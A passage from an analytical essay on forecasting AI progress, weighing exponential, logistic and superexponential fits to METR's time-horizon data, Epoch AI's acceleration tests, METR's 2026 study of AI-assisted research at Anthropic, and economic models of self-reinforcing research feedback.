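Suppose Opus 4.6's true time horizon was 12 hours and the trend was exactly at its inflection point. The earlier exponential would have predicted 24 hours, well within the measurement's interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. A measurement this uncertain could rule out the exponential only once the exponential forecast exceeded 5.5 times the actual value, the ratio of 66 hours to 12. By then, the curve that levels off would be at 82% of its ceiling, almost nine months past its inflection point.

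A year of measurements may not be enough to distinguish an exponential from a curve that levels off. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it should double three times between two readings taken a year apart. If it follows a logistic curve with its inflection point midway between the readings, it should double one and a half times. If each reading is accurate to within a factor of two and the errors are independent, the combined error is about 1.4 doublings, so the two ranges (1.6 to 4.4 doublings and 0.1 to 2.9) overlap. Testing more models between the two readings would narrow both ranges.

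The height of the ceiling is even harder to estimate than the date of the slowdown. Since f = A/K, the ceiling K is the current time horizon A divided by f, the fraction by which growth has slowed. If the current time horizon is 40 hours, the ceiling is 800 hours if growth has slowed by 5% and 200 hours if it has slowed by 20%. METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 is 129 days, with a 95% interval from 104 to 158 days, so the growth rate is uncertain by roughly 20%. The estimate is too imprecise to tell whether the ceiling is 200 hours, 800 hours, or nonexistent.

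METR gives two reasons for not using a logistic curve. The first is that when the data cover only the left side of an S-curve, small differences in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling. The second is that the logistic curve is a poor fit because METR has seen no evidence of a slowdown. The second reason goes too far, since a logistic curve with a ceiling of many thousands of hours would fit the data as well as the exponential does. The lack of a visible slowdown is evidence only against ceilings close to the current time horizon.

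### The argument that the slowdown has already begun

In February 2026, Ge and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania argued that METR's data do not support exponential growth. They fitted a logistic curve to the 50% time horizons of the 15 models that METR had labelled state of the art, from GPT-2 (February 2019) to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025). The curve's inflection point fell on 6 June 2025. METR had mentioned a similar fit in an appendix to its original paper, but had put the inflection point far in the future.

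An inflection point that early implies a low ceiling. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a time horizon of 59 minutes. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's was about 2.9 hours, judging by Metavert's statement that Opus 4.5 improved on the previous record by 67%. A logistic curve through both values with its inflection point on 6 June 2025 levels off at about 3.5 hours. This reconstruction is probably close to the curve Ge and colleagues fitted, because it also gives GPT-5 a time horizon of 2 hours 14 minutes, close to METR's estimate of 2 hours 17 minutes.

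Ge and colleagues also offered an explanation of why growth might have looked exponential until then. In 2024 developers began training models to reason in writing before they answer, starting with OpenAI's o1. Ge and colleagues treat this as a separate technology that multiplies the ability of the underlying "base" model:

time horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Base and reasoning ability each follow a separate logistic curve over time, and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants estimated from the data. Models without reasoning training score zero for reasoning. On this account, base ability first grew exponentially as developers used more data and larger models, then flattened because further scaling was too expensive, but the total kept rising because reasoning ability began to grow at about that time.

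In the fitted two-component model, base ability reaches its inflection point on 21 November 2024, about two months after OpenAI released the first version of o1, and reasoning ability reaches its inflection point on 6 June 2026. The model's projections stay close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then level off. The model therefore allows another year of near-exponential growth after mid-2025, when the paper's single logistic curve implies that progress was already slowing.

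Ge and colleagues also prove a general result about multiplying logistic curves, one for each of k technologies, with evenly spaced inflection points. Before the first inflection point, all k technologies contribute equal shares of the growth rate. Each time one levels off, the growth rate drops by one share, until the last levels off and growth stops.

Kurzweil had a similar picture of stacked S-shaped curves, but he expected new ones to keep arriving. We can't tell from the curve whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning is coming, and Ge and colleagues leave that question to people who know the technology.

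### What measuring errors in minutes does to the fit

To compare the curves, Ge and colleagues calculated each curve's mean squared error, which is the average squared difference between the curve and METR's estimates. They don't state the unit, but it must be minutes squared, because every time horizon in the data is under three hours. The last column is the square root, which gives the size of a typical error.

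| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Single logistic curve | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Two components, both logistic | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Two components, flexible curves | 512 | 23 minutes |
| Two components, both exponential | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

Measuring the errors in minutes almost removes the early models from the comparison, so the single logistic curve looks like the clear winner mostly because of how it fits the later models. METR originally estimated time horizons of about 2 seconds for GPT-2, 9 seconds for GPT-3, 36 seconds for GPT-3.5 and 5 minutes for GPT-4. If a curve predicted zero for all four, it would be wrong about four years of progress, but its mean squared error would rise by less than 2. If it missed the last model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, by 10%, the error would rise by about 20.

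Fitting a curve in minutes can hide large proportional errors for early models. To bend where it does, the reconstructed curve has to double about every 75 days before the bend. Traced backwards at that pace, it gives GPT-4 a time horizon of about 7 seconds, which is too low by a factor of roughly 45, and GPT-2 about 7 millionths of a second, too low by a factor of nearly 300,000. The error for GPT-2 is only a thirtieth of a minute, so it barely affects a fit in minutes. On a logarithmic scale, where a 10% error counts the same for every model, these errors would rule the curve out.

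Giving recent models more weight makes some sense, because a forecaster cares more about 2026 than about 2019, and a curve that fits the old models well could miss a recent bend. But METR's measurement errors are roughly proportional to the time horizon, at about a factor of two in each direction, which is a few minutes for GPT-4 and an hour or more for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Fitting a curve by squaring errors in minutes therefore gives the most influence to the least certain measurements. A better way to focus on recent progress is to drop the oldest models and keep the logarithmic scale.

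METR fitted its exponential to the logarithms of task lengths, whereas Ge and colleagues fitted their logistic curve to task lengths in minutes and then measured how well both curves fit in minutes. This gave their curve an advantage. They acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair, that they tested every curve on the data used to fit it, and that their two-component model has more parameters than METR's.

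The two-component exponential model has the worst score in the table, eight times worse than METR's curve. When γ₂ is close to zero, this model is practically the same as a single exponential, so it should be able to match METR's curve. It scored worse because Ge and colleagues fitted it to the results of individual tasks, not to time horizons in minutes. Their scores therefore partly reflect how they fitted each curve, and can't show which shape is right.

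### How the forecasts did against later models

Claude Opus 4.5 came out a few days after the last model that Ge and colleagues used. METR put its time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, well above the reconstructed ceiling of 3.5 hours, and added it to its public page seven weeks before their paper appeared. In December 2025 it was still reasonable to doubt that anything had changed, because the error range included the logistic curve. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that METR thought the upper limit of more than 20 hours was probably noise from limited data, and that at 80% reliability the model managed only 27 minutes, about the same as older models.

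The models of early 2026 fit the curve that levels off much less well. For the six models in METR's recent figures, the curve predicts task lengths between 2.9 and 3.3 hours. METR's estimates are higher for all six, and the intervals for GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Mythos Preview exclude the curve's prediction.

Part of that gap comes from METR's larger set of tasks, which raised some estimates. GPT-5's estimate, for example, rose from 2 hours 17 minutes to about 3 hours in Lee's summary of the newer figures. But raising the whole logistic curve by half still leaves it below the intervals for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. The reported figure for GPT-6 Astra, a working week, is more than ten times the curve's original ceiling.

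Opus 4.6 also exceeded the forecast from METR's original exponential. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes, a doubling every seven months gives about 3 hours for February 2026, nearly the same as the logistic curve's forecast. The actual estimate was 12 hours. A doubling every four months would have given about 7 hours, which is inside the estimate's error range. The result is therefore evidence against both the slowdown and the seven-month trend, and it favours an exponential with a shorter doubling time.

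*AI Doubling Rate*, a course page, projects the old trend of doubling every seven months from a task length of about 5 hours in November 2025 to 10 hours in June 2026 and 40 hours in August 2027. Models soon outpaced this projection. Opus 4.6 passed 10 hours four months early, and METR's November update reported a model at about 40 hours nine months early.

The two-component model did slightly better than the single curve. It stayed close to METR's exponential until July 2026. Doubling every seven months from 2.9 hours gives about 6 hours by then, but Mythos Preview's lower limit was already 8.5 hours in April. The model predicted that growth would flatten after July, but METR found no break in the trend in November. A two-component model with a later bend is still possible.

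In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gives the paper first place in a mock hall of fame for people who declared an exponential over too soon. He shows that the next model landed far above the curve Ge and colleagues had drawn. That criticism is fair, but he also describes the curve as a prediction of the likely future, which they said it was not. They wrote that they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, that continued exponential growth was plausible, and that nobody could rule out either that or a leveling off from the data alone.

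But they also made stronger claims in the same paper. In the abstract, they wrote that the data do not support exponential growth even over shorter periods, and in the conclusion they described the growth as "plateauing or possibly linear". For the version at ICML, a machine-learning conference, they changed the title from a question to a statement, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, but kept the disclaimer that they were not trying to establish a rigorous forecast. The evidence supported only their more cautious claim. In early 2026 a logistic curve was still plausible, but the data didn't show that the trend had begun to level off.

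### Four shapes that fit equally well

*(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* makes the same cautious argument with better statistics. It relates models' results on individual tasks from METR's enlarged set, for models up to GPT-5.2, to the logarithm of the time each task takes a human. Unlike METR's method, it also allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty.

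The analysis then tries four shapes for the growth of ability, which corresponds to the logarithm of the time horizon. If ability grows in a straight line, the time horizon grows exponentially. If ability follows a quadratic curve, the time horizon grows faster than exponentially. A power law can make it grow faster or slower than exponentially, and a saturating curve makes it level off. All four shapes fit the results about equally well, including results held back to test their predictions. The table gives the average date at which the time horizon reaches two thresholds under each shape, with 95% ranges. The 125-year threshold comes from a forecast of when AI could take over programming.

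| Growth of the time horizon | One-month tasks | 125-year tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 (March 2028–May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031–October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027–October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028–March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027–January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028–January 2033) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

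The exponential and quadratic forecasts differ by ten months on when AI will complete one-month tasks and by more than two and a half years on when it will complete 125-year tasks. The saturating curve almost never reaches either length. Since the data don't show which shape is right, a forecaster's choice depends on her prior beliefs about how AI progress works.

The ranges are also too narrow, as noted in the analysis, because it treats the human working times as exact. The analysis also included a hyperbolic curve. The estimated date when that curve reaches infinity hardly moved from the starting assumption, so the data contained almost no information about that date.

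In the comments, a member of METR's staff objected that the main analysis left out the older models. He guessed that the best fit for the whole period since 2019 would be an exponential or a power law that grows slightly faster than an exponential. When the older models were added, the four shapes still fitted about equally well, but the longer record had a kink shortly before Claude 3.5 Sonnet in mid-2024 that no single smooth curve matched easily. Older data make it easier to exclude strange shapes, but they are less useful for predicting the next two years if the trend has changed since.

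The level of the time horizon is uncertain as well as the shape of its trend, especially at 80% reliability. If some tasks are much harder than others of the same length, a system may succeed on the typical two-hour task but fail on many others. Allowing for this made the forecast dates for completing one-month tasks at 80% reliability 11 to 20 months later, depending on the shape of the trend. The statistician who works with METR built a similar model and got 80% time horizons about twice as long as METR's own, whereas this analysis got much shorter ones. He suspected the difference came from how each model handled tasks without measured human times.

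### Should we expect the trend to last as long again?

Alexander makes his own forecast in Astral Codex Ten without fitting a curve. He assumes by default that a trend nobody understands will last about as long again as it already has. He dates the current era of AI progress from 2019, seven years before he wrote, so by default he expects it to last about another seven. He puts the chance that it lasts less than two more years at 22%.

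The figure follows from assuming that we are observing the trend at a random moment in its life. Suppose it has lasted T years so far and will last L years in total. The fraction we have seen, T/L, is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The trend will end within another y years if L is less than T + y, which means that T/L is more than T/(T + y). The chance of that is

1 − T/(T + y) = y/(T + y)

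For a trend that has lasted 7 years (T = 7), the chance that it ends within the next 2 years (y = 2) is 2/9, or 22%. The chance that it ends within the next 7 years is 50%, so the median forecast is that it lasts another 7 years. There is a 10% chance that it ends within about nine months and a 10% chance that it lasts more than another 63 years.

The formula also gives the trend a 78% chance of lasting at least two more years. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the time horizon would grow about 100-fold in that time, from a working week to about two working years. That is a very strong conclusion to draw from the trend's age alone.

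The answer also depends heavily on when the trend began. Alexander notes that we could count from GPT-1, which he dates to 2017. The trend would then be nine years old, which lowers the chance that it ends within two years to 18%. But his rule, as he states it, counts from the last time the trend changed shape, and METR's data have a kink around the middle of 2024, only about two years before he wrote. If we count from then, the chance of another change within two years is 50%, but that includes the chance of a further speed-up as well as of levelling off.

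It is also doubtful that we observe the trend at a random moment, as the formula assumes. In Alexander's example, a walker passes a geyser and reads on a sign how long ago it last erupted. The walker's arrival has nothing to do with the geyser, but people write about a technological trend because it has become impressive. If a trend attracts most attention late in its life, the formula will underestimate the chance that it will end soon.

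Alexander's example of airspeed records shows how badly the rule can fail. When the SR-71 set its record in 1976, the record had been rising for 73 years, since the first powered flight in 1903. The rule would have given less than a 3% chance that the rise would end within two years, but it ended immediately. One failure can't refute a rule that allows for such events, and the rule is meant only for trends that nobody understands, whereas people did understand the trend in airspeed.

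Alexander uses his default against people who predict a ceiling for AI without explaining it, but it also applies to people who expect the trend to continue. If they have no explanation for why it should last, they have to accept an 18% to 50% chance that it will change within two years, depending on when they count the trend as starting.

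## Has AI progress become faster than a steady exponential?

AI progress sped up around 2024 on most of the measures researchers have checked, and it seems to have sped up again since late 2025 inside at least one company, Anthropic. It is much less clear whether progress is still accelerating, because a trend that steepens once and then continues at its new rate looks the same for a while as one that keeps getting steeper.

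### One break or continuing acceleration?

Suppose a time horizon doubles twice in the first year and three times in the second. The table shows the total number of doublings if the rate had stayed at two a year, if it stays at three, and if it keeps rising by half every year.

| End of year | Steady exponential | One break | Continuing acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
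| 3 | 6 | 8 | 9.5 |
| 4 | 8 | 11 | 16.25 |

At the end of year 2, we can rule out the steady exponential, but we can't yet tell one break from continuing acceleration. By the end of year 4, one break has multiplied the time horizon by about 2,000 and continuing acceleration has multiplied it by about 78,000. The one-break case, in the middle column, is two ordinary exponentials in succession, so only continuing acceleration is superexponential throughout. We need growth rates from at least three periods to tell these two cases apart.

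A total can also accelerate when none of its parts does. Benjamin Todd gives the example of AI companies' combined revenue in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* It grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic 10-fold. As Anthropic's share of the total rose, the overall growth rate moved towards Anthropic's. If both companies kept to their own rates, overall growth would level off at about 10-fold a year.

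The record for the best AI model behaves a little differently because it is a maximum rather than a sum. If a new kind of model improves faster than the old kind, the record follows the old trend until the new kind overtakes it and then follows the new trend, with a single break between the two.

### Epoch AI's test of eight curves

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for a change of this sort in four measures:

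- the ECI, extended back to March 2022 with a score for GPT-3.5
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- an index built from several sets of maths problems
- an index built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks

Epoch AI built the two new indexes with the same kind of item-response model that underlies the ECI. It then fitted eight curves to each measure. The curves differ in what they imply about the rate of progress.

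| Curve | Rate of progress on the index |
|---|---|
| Single straight line | Constant |
| Reasoning split | One constant rate for reasoning models, another for the rest |
| Piecewise line | Constant, or changes once |
| Log-augmented line | Rises, but more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | Rises at a pace that depends on the exponent |
| Exponential | Rises by the same percentage each year |
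| Hyperbolic | Rises without limit before a finite date |

These names describe the shape of the index, so they can mislead when the index is already a logarithm. For METR's measure, the single straight line means that the time horizon grows exponentially at a steady rate. The curve labelled "exponential" is a double exponential, in which the time horizon's doubling time shrinks by the same percentage every year.

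A more flexible curve nearly always fits old data better, so Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted later models. It fitted each curve to an early stretch of data, at least four or five points, and measured its error on the models that came afterwards. Then it added one data point, refitted the curves and measured again, repeating this until it reached the end of the data. The first stretch ended in June 2024 for the ECI and in January 2024 for the time horizon. Epoch AI had decided in advance to rank the curves mainly by their errors over the six months after each stretch.

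Companies now release models more often, which can make progress look faster on a plot. Epoch AI therefore repeated the analysis with four versions of each dataset, including one that interpolates daily between record-setting models. It also dropped single observations, or blocks of a tenth of the data, to see whether a different curve would then have ranked first.

On three of the four measures, progress had clearly sped up compared with a single straight line from 2023 onwards. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models did best across these three. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models. On the fourth measure, WeirdML, the single straight line predicted best.

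Epoch AI suggests that WeirdML differs because it gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused their recent training on that kind of work. But WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a break. The three measures that sped up rely heavily on maths and programming, where computers can check the answers. Developers can train models by trial and error on such problems much more easily than on work that needs a human judge.

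The reasoning split describes well what happened once reasoning models arrived, but its success doesn't mean anyone could have foreseen the break. The curve needs a label for each model, and in the first half of 2024 there were no reasoning models to label. Epoch AI also warns that the label covers several changes that came within a few months of each other, including more computation per answer and heavier use of reinforcement learning, so the study can't show which of them mattered.

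It also doesn't settle whether progress is still accelerating. The reasoning split implies one break and then a steady rate, but several curves with a continually rising rate also did well, and Epoch AI concludes that it cannot determine the growth rate. A six-month test has little power to detect acceleration. Suppose an index is gaining 15 points a year. If that rate holds, the index gains 7.5 points in six months. If the rate rises by 5 points a year every year, the index gains about 8.1 points, and no benchmark can measure that difference. After three years, the gains would be 45 and 67.5 points.

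### Did the new benchmarks bend the axis?

One objection is that the tests changed in 2024 along with the models. Researchers published many new benchmarks around then, mostly in maths, coding and multi-step reasoning, and these distinguish strong models from weak ones more clearly than the older benchmarks did. The switch to these benchmarks could make steady improvement look like a speed-up.

Long tasks show differences between systems more clearly because errors compound. If one system gets 90% of single steps right and another gets 95%, their success rates on tasks that require ten independent steps are about 35% and 60%, a gap of 25 percentage points instead of 5.

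The ECI's formula is meant to correct for this. It estimates a separate slope for each benchmark, and the steeper the slope, the smaller the capability gap implied by a given gap in scores. The correction may be too small. In Epoch AI's estimates, benchmarks from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones, but the fitting procedure pulls unusual slopes towards the rest, and without that pull the ratio is about 2. If 2 is right, the index overstates recent gains relative to earlier ones by about a third (2/1.5 ≈ 1.33). This is much less than the two- to threefold difference in Epoch AI's reasoning split.

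The objection is stronger against the time horizon. METR's formula has a slope for each AI agent but none for each kind of task, even though the task set combines very short software actions with much longer jobs. The short actions make up about a quarter of the set, and the models' raw scores start to climb faster at about the point where the models have finished the short actions. Because the ECI and the time horizon may share the same flaw, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

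A subtler version of the objection is that the new benchmarks tilted the index towards models trained to reason, just as adding coding benchmarks would favour models good at coding. Estimating the slopes correctly wouldn't remove that tilt.

The two versions make different predictions. If the axis is merely stretched beyond a certain level, progress should appear to speed up among all models that reach that level, whether or not they reason. Researchers could test this by comparing reasoning and non-reasoning models as they pass through the same range of scores. If progress also speeds up there among non-reasoning models, the axis is probably the cause. If it speeds up only among reasoning models, either the speed-up is real or the index favours them. To tell which, researchers would need a fixed set of tasks outside maths and coding that is hard enough for the newest models, easy enough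 for those of 2022, and chosen without looking at which models do well. WeirdML is the closest match in Epoch AI's study, and it shows no break. That result is equally consistent with the objection and with Epoch AI's own explanation.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

The main evidence for a later speed-up comes from a study of Anthropic that METR published on 5 November 2026. METR worked with the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the report at length, says METR's access included scores for unreleased models, training compute, records of algorithmic efficiency, staff surveys and about 15 interviews.

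METR's central measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR judges that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3.

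According to Epoch AI, progress had already sped up in 2024 with the first reasoning models, so METR is comparing the past year with a period when progress was mostly fast already. That would make two speed-ups in about two years, which looks more like continuing acceleration than a single break does. But the first speed-up appears in industry-wide data and the second in one company's models on a different index, so together they don't show a single trend speeding up twice. METR also notes that the earlier rate may have been unusually low.

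Part of the evidence comes from models that outsiders can't test. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express) reports that METR's data included three unreleased models that finished training between July and October 2026. Anthropic's technical report on its Haiku 5.5 model gave an earlier estimate of 1.7. Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models. Zvi concedes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate.

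When a plot includes unreleased models, the comparison is also fair only if every model is dated the same way. Suppose a company normally releases a model three months after finishing it. If an analyst used release dates for the older models and the end of training for the newest, a one-year gap on the plot between an older model and the newest would represent 15 months of progress, and steady progress would look 1.25 times as fast.

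METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but calls that number very uncertain. Anthropic is now progressing at 1.9 times its old rate. If the contributions simply add up, it would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help. People still direct the work, and CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR did not think AI could yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training.

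Readers can't check the 80%, because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the report and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, replied that publishing the causes of the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify, in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). His reason may be good, but the public still has to take the explanation largely on METR's word. The 1.9 is better supported than the 80%, because METR published the measurement behind it.

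### Could other inputs explain it?

Some sceptics think that spending explains more of the progress than METR allows. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, whose author works at OpenAI, lists David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind among them. The sceptics objected that the public report lacks empirical rigour, and that Anthropic's capabilities seem to be growing because its spending on compute is growing even faster.

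Fast growth in compute can explain why capabilities grow quickly, but it doesn't necessarily explain why they started growing faster. If compute triples every year and a capability index rises by 10 points for each tripling, the index gains 10 points every year. For the index to gain 19 points a year from compute alone, compute would have to triple 1.9 times a year, or grow about eightfold. METR says it is confident that no speed-up in the scaling of training compute caused the acceleration.

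Besides training compute, companies need compute for experiments, and they can hire researchers or buy data. Luisa Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, summarises METR's view that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the speed-up but can't explain why it has lasted. That isn't obvious for hiring, since new researchers keep working after the hiring stops. Their effect should fade as the easier ideas run out, but a year may be too short to see this. Outsiders can't work out how much these inputs contributed without the redacted figures on staff and experiments.

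### How much faster would the researchers have to be?

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why AI assistance must have made the researchers far more than twice as productive if it really has doubled the pace of progress. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study and has not seen the full version.

Capability depends on training compute and on better algorithms. Suppose the old rate of progress was 1, with 0.5 from compute and 0.5 from algorithms. If the total rate doubles to 2 while compute still supplies 0.5, algorithms must supply 1.5, three times as much as before. If algorithms had instead supplied two-thirds of progress, they would need to improve 2.5 times as fast.

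Finding better algorithms in turn takes both labour and experiments. A common economic formula, the Cobb-Douglas function, gives the two equal weight:

research output = √(labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute doesn't change, tripling the output requires nine times as much labour. The table repeats the calculation for the whole range that METR thinks possible. It assumes that half of normal progress comes from algorithms and that AI causes all of the speed-up.

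| Overall speed-up | Speed-up in algorithms | Extra labour needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.6-fold |
| 2 | 3 | 9-fold |
| 3 | 5 | 25-fold |

Cotra estimates that the labour needed is 4 to 9 times the old level, allowing for uncertainty about how much of the speed-up AI caused. She then raises this estimate to perhaps 10 times, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner.

Anthropic's staff gave a similar answer in informal polls. Users of the most capable internal model said that AI made them, on average, about 12 times as productive. Cotra finds the match surprisingly good. But METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers. The table also shows that this kind of calculation could have matched almost any answer from 3 to 25.

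Code output is a less subjective measure. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing for himself, calculated from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output, assuming that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. If AI writes longer code for the same job, the gain is smaller. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with him.

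### When does feedback produce a runaway?

Faster research leads to better AI, which can speed up research again. Whether this produces an exponential or something faster depends on two opposing effects. Ord takes them from a standard model of economic growth, applied to a case where AI does all the research and the amount of compute is fixed. Let A be the efficiency of the AI systems, so that doubling A doubles the research labour that the same computers can supply. The growth rate of A is then

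growth rate = constant × A^(λ − β)

The exponent λ measures how much extra labour helps. It is at most 1, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

A feedback loop is not enough to produce even a steady exponential. If λ and β are equal, the growth rate never changes and A grows exponentially. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, every doubling of A raises the growth rate by 15%, which is hyperbolic growth. If β is 0.8, every doubling lowers the growth rate by 13%, so growth is slower than exponential even though AI is doing all the research and getting better at it.

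The equation treats improvement as continuous, but AI developers have to train one model before it can help build the next. Ord calls the time for one cycle of this loop the generation time, and shows that growth can approach infinity at a finite date only if generation times shrink towards zero fast enough to have a finite sum. This is because each cycle adds only a finite amount, so infinitely many cycles would have to fit in before that date.

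An old example comes from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose AI researchers run on computers whose speed they themselves double, and the first doubling takes two years. The researchers then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on. The total is

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

and after four years the speed is infinite.

If making a new generation of chips can never take less than three months, the first four doublings take 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, and every later doubling takes 3 months. Growth accelerates for 45 months and then becomes an ordinary, though very fast, exponential. If each generation also brought a bigger percentage gain than the last, growth would stay superexponential but would never reach infinity at a finite date. Ord argues that when we account for generation times, a strong loop normally produces superexponential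 growth without a singularity, and the hyperbola is the special case.

A shrinking doubling time is evidence that progress is accelerating, but not that it is hyperbolic. The doubling time can shrink because each new model is a bigger improvement than the last, even if the time between generations stays the same. To argue for a hyperbola, a forecaster would have to show that developers are producing each generation in less time than the one before, and explain how they could continue to.

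### How strong is the loop now?

Tom Davidson works at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. His *Updates from METR report* (2026) divides the loop into three links: better models supply more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces better models.

METR's study changed his mind most about the first link. About two years' worth of progress on the index seems to have produced a much larger increase in research labour than he had expected. He learned less about the second link. Progress sped up without any speed-up in training compute, which counts against the extreme view that extra labour barely helps without extra compute, but doesn't rule out the more moderate view that a shortage of compute will cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. On the third link, he thinks research effort may have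 produced slightly more progress than people believed.

The links are partly alternative explanations for the faster progress. If AI did not cause it, and hiring and experiments did not speed up much, ordinary research effort must have become more productive than expected, which would also strengthen the loop. Davidson concludes that the evidence favours accelerating progress once AI has fully automated AI research, but that it "could still go either way".

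The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, reached a more sceptical conclusion in September 2026, before METR's study appeared. He estimated that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. A loop can be that weak and still speed things up. Suppose every 1% improvement in AI leads, through faster research, to a further improvement of x%. That improvement leads to another, and the total is

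1 + x + x² + x³ + … = 1/(1 − x)

If the loop sustains itself only when x reaches 1, a loop 5 to 10 times too weak has an x between 0.1 and 0.2. Such a loop raises an outside improvement of 1% to a total of 1.11–1.25% and produces no further gains.

This simple calculation isn't Naam's own model, but it shows why METR's doubling doesn't by itself refute him. A large boost from AI assistance reflects how much AI helps now, while whether the loop sustains itself depends on how much more AI will help after the next improvement. The evidence on that point is METR's statement that it saw no significant bottlenecks for the next 12 months, and METR says it isn't confident in that assessment. Naam also acknowledges that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

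### Naming the signs in advance

In a 2021 paper, the Yale economist William Nordhaus showed how to use economic statistics to test whether computers are about to make growth accelerate without limit. Such acceleration requires computers to be good substitutes for workers and other ordinary inputs. If they are, then as computers get cheaper, businesses should buy so many more that total spending on them rises.

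The usual formula for this is

spending on computers / spending on labour = constant × (wage / price of computing)^(σ − 1)

where σ measures how easily one replaces the other. Suppose computing becomes half as expensive relative to labour. If σ is 1.5, the spending ratio rises by 41%. If σ is 0.5, it falls by 29%, because businesses need people to work with the computers and labour becomes the scarce part. Only in the first case can cheap computing gradually take over the economy. Capital's share of national income should then keep rising, and growth in productivity should speed up.

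Most of Nordhaus's tests came out negative. A few indicators were moving in the predicted direction, including capital's share of income, but so slowly that he put any singularity about a century or more away. His data end before ChatGPT, so they don't capture the effect of recent AI. The tests would also respond late, because a company could double the speed of its research long before national productivity figures moved.

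Anthropic has set itself a test that should detect acceleration much sooner. As Cotra describes it, the company's July 2026 safety policy defines "dramatic acceleration" as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, with AI as a plausible cause. In August the company said it had not reached that threshold, and in its stock-market listing documents it said it "may imminently" reach it. Cotra reads METR's study as showing that Anthropic has already reached it. The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes 2, so the published measurement can't show whether she is right. Because the threshold is a single rate, crossing it would not show whether the rate was still rising.

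## How much of the growth comes from growing inputs?

On current estimates, raw computing power accounts for between 30% and 70% of the growth in effective compute. The range is wide because nobody has measured the improvement in algorithms precisely. Developers have obtained most of the extra computing power by spending more, and they can't keep raising their spending at the present rate for long. When spending grows more slowly, the time horizon will probably keep growing exponentially, but it will take longer to double.

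### Exponential inputs, linear or exponential outputs

Suppose a model's test score rises with the logarithm of C, the compute used to train it:

score = a + b × log₁₀(C)

Each tenfold increase in compute adds b points to the score, whether a developer goes from 10 chips to 100 or from 10,000 to 100,000. If compute multiplies by g every year, the score gains b × log₁₀(g) points every year. Exponential growth in compute therefore produces linear growth in the score. If b is 20 and compute grows fivefold every year, the score gains about 14 points a year.

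Now suppose that the time horizon rises as a power of compute:

time horizon = k × C^γ

Multiplying C by g multiplies the time horizon by g^γ. That factor is the same every year, so the time horizon grows exponentially, and its doubling time in years is

ln(2) / (γ × ln(g))

With γ = 0.5 and fourfold growth in compute, the time horizon doubles once a year.

Both formulas can hold for the same models, just as the ECI and METR's time horizon can describe the same progress. On either scale, steady progress requires exponential growth in compute, and if compute stops growing, the output stops growing too.

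### Chess, weather and oil

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) compares decades of performance records from five fields with the computing power used to achieve them. In all five, performance improved linearly while computing power grew exponentially.

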